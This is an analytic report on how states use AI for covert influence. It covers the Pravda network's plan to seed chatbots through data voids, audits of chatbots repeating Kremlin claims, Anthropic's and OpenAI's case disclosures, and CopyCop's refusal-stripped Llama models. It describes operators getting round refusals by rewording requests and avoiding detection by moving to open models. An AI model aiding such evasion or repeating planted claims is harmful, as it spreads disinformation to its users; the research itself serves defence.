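The Pravda network seems designed to influence chatbots. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard had identified 150 sites by March 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) puts the number at 280 by that December. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was meant to influence chatbots rather than people. John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, openly described such a strategy at a Moscow round table in January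 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The network publishes more than any commercial farm with a known article count. Nukta reports that NewsGuard put its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, or 300,000 a month. *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty* (Boliński, 2026) gives 17,000 articles a day on 286 sites for what appears to be the same network, or about 510,000 a month. The bold value of *f* was 180,000.

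If the Kremlin is behind the Pravda network, as NewsGuard says, then Russia's known output already exceeds the minimum capacity that content farms imply, and the farms add nothing to what direct observation shows about Russia. But the network copies articles instead of writing them, so its size is poor evidence of how much Russia uses language models. Copying has been easy for decades, and the network probably needs AI mainly for translation, if at all.

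### The Social Design Agency's plans

The SDA also planned to write for search engines and chatbots. Baker and Bengani reviewed 73 leaked files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, that describe Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence them. Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo, but Bloomberg found independent internet records for all 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots, and almost all of them shared one Russian address. Thomas Rid, a disinformation expert at Johns Hopkins University, also assumes that the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

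The largest number in the files is a claim of 200,000 pages for Germany, but accounts differ on whether those pages already existed. Baker and Bengani write that a January 2026 planning document described them as already created. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, quote a description of an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" that already contained them, while osna.fm presents 200,000 as the planned size. Nobody has published the names of the sites, so outsiders can't check. Even a genuine document can contain an inflated number, especially when a contractor is reporting to the officials who pay it.

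If the claim is true, the collection is large but not extraordinary. A farm publishing at the bold value of *f* would produce as many pages in about five weeks. The SDA planned to edit only a small part of the collection by hand. Bloomberg reports a target of 100 articles a month for search engines, while osna.fm reports 500 manual edits and 200 search-optimised articles. Even 500 a month is 0.25% of the pages. The rest would presumably make the site look like a real reference work, much as copied news made DC Weekly look like a newspaper.

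The Armenian plan was to copy Wikipedia, see which pages attracted the most readers and insert pro-Russian material into those. The proposal, dated 14 April 2026, said the site could have 5,000 visitors a day within three months, a period ending more than a month after the election. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that already existed by the election. Their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the vote. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can succeed, because they need many editors to stay up to date.

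The files also show that the SDA had other ways of getting attention. In September 2025, six people left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and the agency boasted in an internal report about the worldwide news coverage. The German pages, which nobody outside the agency is known to have found, probably got far less attention.

### Why tests of chatbots disagree

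The leak shows what the SDA wanted chatbots to do. Researchers test whether chatbots do this by asking them about false claims that Russia has promoted, and the results vary widely. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in 2026, collecting 128 answers from each, and found that 70% of Claude's answers and 71% of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four other chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported such a claim.

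Part of the difference is in what each team counted. The index's researchers asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that they say it had not captured. Claude answered that Russia's Ministry of Defence had announced this, but that it could find no independent confirmation. That answer contains the claim, so it counts as a repetition, although it also warns the reader. The index's figures can be broken down by what each model did with the claim:

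| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with Alyukov and colleagues' 5%. The gap is still large, and the choice of questions probably explains much of it. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately built its questions from data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Suppose that a share *v* of an audit's questions fall in data voids, and that a chatbot repeats false claims in a share *r* of its answers to those questions and almost never otherwise. The audit will then find false claims in about *v* × *r* of all answers. If *r* is 70%, audits of the same chatbot could correctly report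 70% when every question falls in a data void and 5% when only one in 14 does.

Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites only in answers to specific questions. They asked each of 13 questions 32 times in total across the four chatbots. Three questions were about broad claims that the media had widely debunked. The other ten were much more specific, including five from an earlier NewsGuard audit. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or about 11% of the answers to the specific questions. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda page to support a false claim.

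Even so, data voids don't explain everything, since most of Alyukov and colleagues' questions were already obscure. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim were about the specific questions, the rate for those questions would be under 7%, compared with 20% and 34% in the later audit. The two audits tested different models more than a year apart. Some of the earlier voids may also have been less empty than they looked, because NewsGuard had published its findings on the Pravda network a month before Alyukov and colleagues' test, and a chatbot could have found those too.

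NewsGuard's audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and counted some answers as repetitions even though the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. The style of the questions also matters. In an April 2026 audit of Claude, NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbot as an innocent user, as someone asking a leading question and as a propagandist. The propagandist's questions test whether Claude will help spread a falsehood, which is a different risk from misleading an ordinary user.

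Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models with 75 questions in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude models scored highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, which fits the ranking in the Global Disinformation Index's audit.

### How many pages it takes to fill a void

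If data voids are the weak point, a state may need very few pages to exploit one. When Claude searched for news about Volnoye, every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the same ministry. In October 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported concern that foreign governments might groom chatbots to influence AI-assisted searches. Five days later, a single fake video started a false story accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

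The Global Disinformation Index also tested Claude with a list of 191 known propaganda sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often, in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but it suggests that the claims were available elsewhere. Sadeghi describes something similar from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims from other pro-Russian sources.

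Sadeghi concludes that saturation is the problem, because a claim that appears on dozens of sites will survive the removal of any one of them. That is a good reason to publish on several unrelated sites, but a weaker reason to publish 3.6 million articles a year, since most of them will be about events that reputable outlets also cover. NewsGuard found that nearly all the chatbots it tested correctly described the massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity, despite Russian material denying it.

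Volume is more useful for covering many obscure subjects at once. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist, and several chatbots repeated the story because hardly anyone else had written about him. But people had to hear of Hansen before they would ask about him, so invented stories still need distribution, even when the target is a chatbot.

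Languages with less reliable news offer more openings. In September 2026, Policy Genome asked AI models the same questions in several languages for its *Narrative Monitor*. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. This shows that the language of a question affects what a model is likely to find, though it doesn't prove that the models used those sources.

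*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) looked for the effects of a campaign of fake videos that showed Western rock stars criticising Pashinyan. Months after the videos, the journalists asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally famous artists had criticised him, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes. However, Claude's main example in Russian was the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian, who was not among the musicians reported in the fake videos. The journalists found no such criticism by Tankian, so this may have been an ordinary chatbot error unrelated to the campaign.

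Step 4 therefore holds for a state that wants to influence chatbots on many neglected subjects, or in languages with few reliable sources. Such a state has a reason to publish on a farm's scale, as the Pravda network already does. The step doesn't hold for a state that wants to change the minds of a few thousand particular people, or to put one scandal into the news. How much the chatbot route matters depends on *v*, the share of real users' questions that fall in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues suspect that *v* is small, and suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots so that outsiders could estimate it.

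## What AI companies' disclosures show and what they miss

Some states have a reason to publish as much as a content farm does, and step 5 of the argument is that states use language models on a large scale. The companies that host the models are well placed to check this because they can read operators' requests. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations it had stopped since the previous December. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described four more in February, and the company reported another in August and two in October.

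### Anthropic's nine cases

| Operation | Who was behind it | Output | Breakout category | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group | Daily radio and Telegram content | Four | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
| Russian state-media desks | Staff and contractors of Russian state outlets | Articles, captions and voice-over scripts | No rating | Own detection |
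| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | Three state propaganda institutions | Plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Three | Own investigation |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake accounts, reports, testimony and dossiers | Three | Own investigation |
| LKM Company | French advertising agency, clients unknown | 8,913 articles | Two | Continuing regional investigations |
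| Malaysian election platform | Istanbul technology company, clients unknown | About 1,000 fake accounts and a news site | Two | Own detection |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One operator who favoured the Awami League, a party out of power | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Three | Own investigation |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled opposition group | Posts, videos and live conversations | Two | Own investigation |
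| Kenyan political posts | A marketer, client unknown | Batches of 50 posts | One | Tip from OpenAI |

The four cases linked to governments (Central African, Russian media, Iranian and Emirati) involved only nine Claude accounts in total, while the Bangladeshi operator alone went through 29. Accounts are a crude measure, because a whole office can share one, but they are almost the only measure Anthropic gives for all four government-linked cases. It reports story totals only for LKM and the Bangladeshi operator, and it found no government behind either. Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate *O*, the covert output attributed to states, in pages.

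Anthropic found most of the nine operations itself, but not the radio operation, which had the highest rating. OpenAI shared the Kenyan case after noticing that an operator had returned to OpenAI's service.

### What the state-linked operators asked for

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the Central African capital, ran the radio operation through Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner says the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded like the work of local journalists. The national broadcaster also carried some of this material, in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign reporters.

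Much of the operator's other work was office administration. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

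The Russian state-media case is only partly covert. Some of the text appeared under the outlets' own names, including a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's wording exactly, and such posts don't belong in *U*, a state's covert output. The covert part was making one claim appear to come from several independent sources. The former Sputnik Moldova editor arranged for the same story to appear in a chain of outlets so that each seemed to confirm the others, and a contractor fed a Telegram channel that posed as independent. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude. One Telegram post that it matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

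The Moldovan case also gives some idea of how quickly Anthropic acts. The editor spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity it stopped from December onwards, so it closed the account at least two months after the vote.

The three Iranian institutions used Claude largely to plan and organise the work of human staff. Claude wrote operating manuals, systems of fake personas, lists of targets and documents for a ministry, including arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One institution, based in a seminary in Mashhad, ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' reports, and it paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Another operator attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND.

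The operator of the UAE campaign worked from a single account. The account's standing instructions described a mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and the operator compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists and United Nations investigators. The operator also copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports, and wrote speeches that did not mention the UAE for two people to give as testimony at the UN Human Rights Council.

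Anthropic's account of that testimony is inconsistent. Its list of general trends includes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study the company says it cannot confirm whether any of it reached the intended audience. If diplomats did hear it, two short speeches may have helped the UAE more than everything the 300 fake accounts posted.

Hardly any of this resembles a content farm. The operations that do are LKM's newsrooms, Malaysia Pulse and the Bangladeshi fake-news system, none of which has a known government client. The number of pages a small commercial operator publishes in a month, *f*, is a poor guide to the value of a staff-scoring system or a speech at the UN. The state-linked cases are therefore evidence that states use language models covertly, but they provide little evidence that states use them to publish on the scale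 of a content farm.

### OpenAI's cases from August and October

The International Burke Institute filled a website with articles without using ChatGPT. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, about migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

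The investigation began with the AI-written social media posts that promoted the site. One operator asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which led OpenAI to another part of the operation. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's own accounts had few. Meta then used information from OpenAI to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on academic sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, and its website stayed online.

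So an AI company can expose material that its own model didn't write, if the operators use the model for something else.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the two October cases, which spread further. The company named the Russian one Dark Clark after Mia Clark, an invented persona who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the think tank's published material appeared to be original research by employees in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

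The fakes did attract attention. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released an audio clip in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a similar clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

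Dark Clark's Category Five rating came from a different tactic. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The operators needed someone to believe a false identity but did not need a network of websites.

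The group's reports are unusually good evidence because they also describe work done without AI. They are not wholly reliable, though. NPR notes that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI could check some of the claims against news coverage and official denials.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any Russian agency, but Johnson reports that Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic linked Politology to the radio operation in Bangui. If Politology ran both, the highest-rated operations in the two companies' reports came from one organisation, and they are weaker evidence of how common such operations are than two unconnected operations would be.

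The operators of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026 they placed almost 100 articles, roughly six a month, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. At 15,000 pages a month, the cautious value of *f*, a farm would publish that many in about five hours. OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines Category Four and LKM only Category Two, although LKM had nearly 90 times as many articles. One of the outlets that ran Bogus Bylines articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers, although the articles often drew few comments. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

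It is unclear whether Bogus Bylines counts as state activity. OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but could not identify either.

### How an operation gets into a report

An operation appears in one of these reports only if its operators use the company's model for something, the company notices and works out who they are, and it then decides to publish. Suppose a state runs *N* covert operations. Let *h* be the share that use a particular company's models for any purpose, *s* the share of those that the company finds and links to the state, and *q* the share of those that it writes about. The number in its reports is then

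*N* × *h* × *s* × *q*

In a hypothetical case, a state runs 40 covert influence operations and uses an AI company's models in 20 of them. If the company identifies 30% of those 20, or six, and publishes half of what it identifies, its reports will cover three operations. If it identified all 20 and still published half, its reports would cover ten. They would still omit the 20 operations that never used its models and the ten it chose not to write about.

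The three shares are unknown because the companies do not disclose how many accounts they examined or how many influence operations they closed without publishing a case study. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Because a government's involvement makes a case more notable, the four state-linked cases out of nine probably overstate the state share of what Anthropic finds. Anthropic may also have stopped several plain systems for mass-producing articles without describing them, since such systems were no longer novel by 2026.

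Operators can also switch from one AI company to another. OpenAI disrupted an operation called A2Z in 2024, and in October 2025 it linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. The connection became public only because both companies published enough detail. In the same report, OpenAI described users of Chinese-language accounts who had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. They used the accounts for phishing and malware rather than propaganda.

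The reports' estimates of reach are also weak because an AI company cannot directly observe what happens to text after someone publishes it. Anthropic found videos on several platforms that matched the Bangladeshi operator's scripts, but could not trace all of the output to the channels that published it. It also could not confirm how much genuine engagement the MEK operation's promotional accounts had attracted. A low Breakout category can therefore mean either that an operation had no audience or that the company could not find one in public sources.

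### CopyCop, a network that ran its own models

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that left AI companies very little to detect. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, uses the name CopyCop for Storm-1516, the operation behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's luxuries. In 2025, its operators had set up at least 200 new websites by September, on top of 94 aimed at Germany's federal election. The total exceeds the roughly 200 websites mentioned in Graphika's review.

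Most of the sites pose as local news outlets, and they differ from commercial content farms mainly in their purpose. A language model fills them with rewritten articles from real news organisations. Recorded Future found evidence that the network uses two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, altered to stop them refusing requests. The models have 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good desktop computer. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

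If the network runs only its own models, *h* in the formula above is zero, and better monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI would make no difference. Musser's cost model predicts that propagandists will switch to open models for routine articles. They have more reason to keep using hosted models for ministerial plans or pitches that must convince an editor. AI companies may therefore see much of states' planning but very little of their mass publishing, the part that most resembles a content farm.

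Using an open-weight model hides the writing from AI companies, but the pages have to be public to reach readers, so other observers could still find CopyCop. Recorded Future connected the sites through shared servers and web addresses registered in batches. It also found leftover model output in the articles, including a Silver City News story that ended with a note that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise.

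Most of the pages seem to have had almost no readers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep such sites in reserve until they need somewhere to place a story, which influencers then spread. DC Weekly used its ordinary articles in much the same way.

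The best evidence of who paid for the network is data that hackers published in November 2026 from devices belonging to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow whom Recorded Future had named as CopyCop's probable operator. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed Dougan's activity. Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom earlier press reports had placed in a GRU unit responsible for sabotage, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Those payments predate Llama 3, so they support the link to the GRU but not the specific claim that the GRU paid for the AI equipment.

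The archive doesn't suggest a lavish programme. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that in May 2022 the same officer asked Dougan to promote a Telegram channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. By 2026 Dougan was complaining about meagre earnings and trying to sell services to officials who had lost interest. Hock reports that the operation, Storm-1516, was nonetheless active before two German state elections that year, so either the work was cheap or other people were doing it.

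### What the companies gain from publishing

AI companies have an interest in how these reports make them look. A list of closed accounts makes a company seem vigilant, and a low Breakout rating suggests its product did little harm. When OpenAI published its first such report in 2024, a commentator in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* called it amusing that the company worried about election misuse while still developing the technology behind it. In the same article, Josh Goldstein of CSET warned against reading too much into a single report.

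The facts of individual cases have held up fairly well. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists in Middle East Monitor, which later took down the author pages. At least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations appeared on the Burke Institute's site, and none had heard of the institute. Anthropic also published unflattering details about itself, such as the 29 accounts in Bangladesh and the Turkish company that got round Claude's refusals by rewording its requests.

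The companies' interests are more likely to affect which cases they publish. A company gains little from describing an operation that it missed for two years or couldn't explain. Outsiders can't see the records, so they can't object when a case is left out. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations wants AI companies to report on a regular schedule, as social media companies have learned to do. That would help most if each report included the total number of influence operations closed, including those that wouldn't make a good story, so that readers could at least calculate *q*.

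### Modest use or careful operators

Most of the operations that AI companies disclose have small audiences. Johnson notes that few of OpenAI's cases rise above Category One or Two, and Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. One explanation is that states make only modest covert use of language models and gain little from it. Another is that the companies catch careless operators and miss competent ones.

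The operators in the disclosed cases made mistakes. The Iranians named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. The UAE's operator built a system that was supposed to be untraceable, but listed senior officials as the intended readers in the system's instructions. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told NPR that Dark Clark's "underlings" had used AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught.

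But companies can attribute an operation to a state partly because its operators make mistakes like these. If a careful government contractor loses a Claude account without revealing its client, the case will look like LKM's, with an identified firm but no identified government. The proportion of careless operators among attributed cases is therefore weak evidence of the proportion among all state operations.

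Better evidence would have to separate the two explanations, and several kinds could.

| Observation | If states make modest use | If careful operators escape |
|---|---|---|
| A leak exposes an operation's own records | They show little AI-written material, or an operation that companies had already reported | They show a great deal of AI-written material that no company had reported |
| A company searches old records with a better detector | It finds few new state operations | It finds many, some of them years old |
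| Investigators date the start of each operation they find | Most are recent | Many had been running for a year or more |
| Outsiders send a company tips | The tips lead to cases much like those it finds itself | The tips lead to larger or more skilful ones |

The leaks are mixed evidence. Dougan's archive shows a poorly paid operator, and Dark Clark's internal reports, in effect leaked by accident, describe work done mostly by people. The Social Design Agency's claim of 200,000 pages for Germany would support the other explanation if somebody confirmed that the pages exist and that a model wrote them. CopyCop already supports it to some extent, since its operators avoided AI companies and still built more than 300 sites in nine months.

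The ages of two operations suggest that OpenAI is slow to discover misuse of ChatGPT, but nobody outside the company knows how long the operators had been using it. The Burke Institute's website was 18 months old when OpenAI exposed it in August 2026, and the first known Bogus Bylines article appeared 15 months before OpenAI exposed that operation in October. If either operation adopted ChatGPT only in the month before its exposure, OpenAI found it quickly.

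Only two cases involve tips, the radio operation, which has the highest rating of Anthropic's nine, and the Kenyan operation, which has the lowest. No company has published the results of searching its old records again, although this would be the most informative of the four tests and a company could do it without anyone else's cooperation.

Both explanations are probably right about different kinds of work. A state that used Claude or ChatGPT to publish tens of thousands of pages a month would make many similar requests, which should be easier to notice than requests for a few memos or a speech. The companies have reported smaller systems of that kind, run by LKM and the Bangladeshi operator, and none run by a state. That is reasonable evidence that states aren't running large content farms on the leading hosted models, but hardly any evidence about what they publish with downloaded models.

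## What platforms remove and what AI-text detectors can find

Platforms and anyone with AI-detection software can look for propaganda that AI companies never saw being written. Step 6 of the argument, that much state activity goes unseen, depends partly on how much these observers miss.

### What Google, Meta and TikTok count

Google publishes a quarterly bulletin listing the covert campaigns it acts against. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) has about 160 short entries, most of which give the number of YouTube channels closed, the languages they used and the side they took. Google provides no total, but the entries add up to 18,524 channels.

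| Where Google traced the campaign | YouTube channels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9,186 | 50% |
| Russia | 2,083 | 11% |
| India | 1,778 | 10% |
| Azerbaijan | 981 | 5% |
| 17 other countries and territories | 1,195 | 6% |
| No country named | 3,301 | 18% |

The country names refer to where the campaigns came from, not who sponsored them. All the Indian campaigns supported Indian parties or politicians, and a party's own supporters could have run them. More than half of the Russian channels belonged to campaigns that Google linked to an unnamed Russian consulting firm.

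The bulletin covers far fewer websites. Google blocked 45 domains from Google News and Discover that quarter. It linked 22 of them to China, 16 to Bulgaria and only one to Russia, although the Bulgarian sites were also pro-Russian. The Russian network CopyCop alone had set up about 300 sites in nine months of 2025.

Meta describes fewer operations in more detail. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, gives figures for 12 networks.

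| Origin, according to Meta | Networks | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 1,263 | 280,500 |
| Russia | 6 | 291 | 110,400 |
| Iran | 3 | 201 | 197,600 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 1 | 88 | 500 |
| France and Spain | 1 | 38 | 189,600 |

The follower totals are rough, because one person can follow several pages and some followers may be fake. The country a network operates from is again a poor guide to who sponsors it. Meta thinks that the Israeli network was an influence-for-hire business with several clients, and that the freelancers in France and Spain were probably working for Russians.

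TikTok has published a separate report on covert operations since May 2024. It disrupted 15 operations with 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year (TikTok, 2024), and later put the total for 2024 at more than 50. It now lists the networks it removes each month, with their countries and their numbers of accounts and followers. In *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, an article on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) highlights a network from Kazakhstan that had nearly 493,000 followers with only six accounts.

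The three companies differ most in what they report about AI. Google's bulletin for the second quarter doesn't mention it, while Meta found some generative AI in every network it described. The campaigns in Google's bulletin surely used AI too, so the companies probably differ in what they choose to record. Meta's finding covers everything from a single artificial profile photo to a fully automated system, so it is of little use for estimating how much text the networks generated.

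Only one of Meta's cases, the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, closely resembles a content farm. It ran news sites in several languages and used a language model to write ordinary articles that surrounded the political ones. The sites had invented reporters with their own social media accounts. But the network was pro-Ukrainian, and Meta traced it to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, not to a government. A Russian network also used AI-generated material on fabricated news sites before Hungary's election, but Meta doesn't say how many articles the sites published.

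### Fewer reports and fewer tips

Platforms' public reporting has become patchier. According to Meta's list, it published a threat report every quarter until May 2025, then one in December 2025 and one in March 2026, followed by the August report. Twitter stopped releasing archives of posts from state-linked accounts around the time Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, calls platforms' reporting inconsistent but says TikTok provides unusually detailed data on covert operations.

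Several organisations that investigated these operations have also closed or shrunk since 2024:

- The Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed networks that Facebook and Twitter had removed, lost most of its staff in mid-2024.
- The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its mandate. The office that replaced it closed in April 2025.
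- The US attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- The US Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers track how posts spread on Facebook, in August 2024.

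Platforms had relied on some of this work. In 2020, an FBI tip led Facebook to PeaceData, the IRA's fake news site. Google's bulletin suggests that outside help matters most for websites. Google credits outside leads in only three of the bulletin's roughly 160 entries (two from the research group DFRLab and one from Meta), but those three entries account for 19 of the 45 domains.

Private researchers still find networks that would otherwise go unreported. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reports finding at least 25 accounts that seemed to be coordinating AI-generated calls for protests. Indicator's *New tool checks when a website was created* reports that Graphika found 43 pro-China domains posing as newspapers such as The New York Times and The Guardian. Graphika's discovery alone involved almost as many domains as Google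 blocked in a quarter. The closures therefore probably reduced the detection rate, but nobody can say by how much.

### Why takedowns are a poor measure of activity

When a platform removes more accounts, there may be more abuse, or the platform may have become better at finding it. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, offers both explanations for a sharp rise in removals by TikTok's American business, which deleted 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June 2026. It also stopped 64.8 million spam accounts from being created. A single spammer who tries to open an account 100 times could add 100 to that second figure without posting a video.

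Google's totals are equally hard to interpret. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* reports 18,532 channels for that quarter, only eight more than in the second quarter of 2026. But Russia accounted for most of the channels in the earlier quarter and only 11% in the later one. The bulletins don't contain enough information to tell whether Russian operators cut back or Google had already removed their older channels.

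Even the totals are uncertain, because readers have to calculate them. PPC Land's *Google dismantles 9,800 channels in Q2 2025 coordinated influence operations* and Storyboard18's *Google removes nearly 11,000 YouTube channels* are based on the same bulletin, but their totals for the second quarter of 2025 differ by about a thousand channels.

The number of accounts removed can also change when the number of operations does not. One long-running Chinese network accounted for 9,173 of the channels that Google closed in the second quarter of 2026, almost half the total. Google closed 1,763 of them in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June. The network seems unlikely to have tripled its work in May and then halved it, and irregular sweeps by Google would produce the same pattern.

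Counting operations instead doesn't fully solve the problem. Meta saw no activity from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign for more than a month from late January 2026. The campaign then returned alongside several smaller ones run by the same organisations, which an analyst could count as one operation or as half a dozen. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) counts "incidents", and its definition of a threat actor includes people who are only after money.

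Large networks don't necessarily have large audiences, either. In Meta's report, the 38 accounts and pages from France and Spain had almost 400 times as many followers as the 88 from Ukraine and Bulgaria. As Antipov points out, TikTok removed over 86 million fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2026, but its reports don't show how many people saw a covert network's posts or how long the network ran before TikTok found it.

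Platform removals are a weak comparison for content farms mainly because platforms have little responsibility for independent websites. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation, describes fake domains as "not relevant to our platform". Meta can remove the accounts that promote a site but not the site itself. It removed 24 accounts and pages belonging to the International Burke Institute, whose pages had about 200 followers, but the institute's website stayed online.

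### Spam rules that ignore the sponsor

Google's policy against scaled content abuse covers a much wider range of websites than its bulletin does, because Google can penalise a casino advertiser and an intelligence agency for the same behaviour without identifying either.

Suppose Google's systems detect 500 new sites full of rewritten news and drop them all from the search results. If a government secretly runs 20 of them, those 20 will not appear in the bulletin or count towards *O*, the covert output that someone has attributed to a state.

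Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that TikTok will also test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. Such a system could catch a propagandist, a seller of fake cures and someone seeking views, and TikTok might record all three as spammers.

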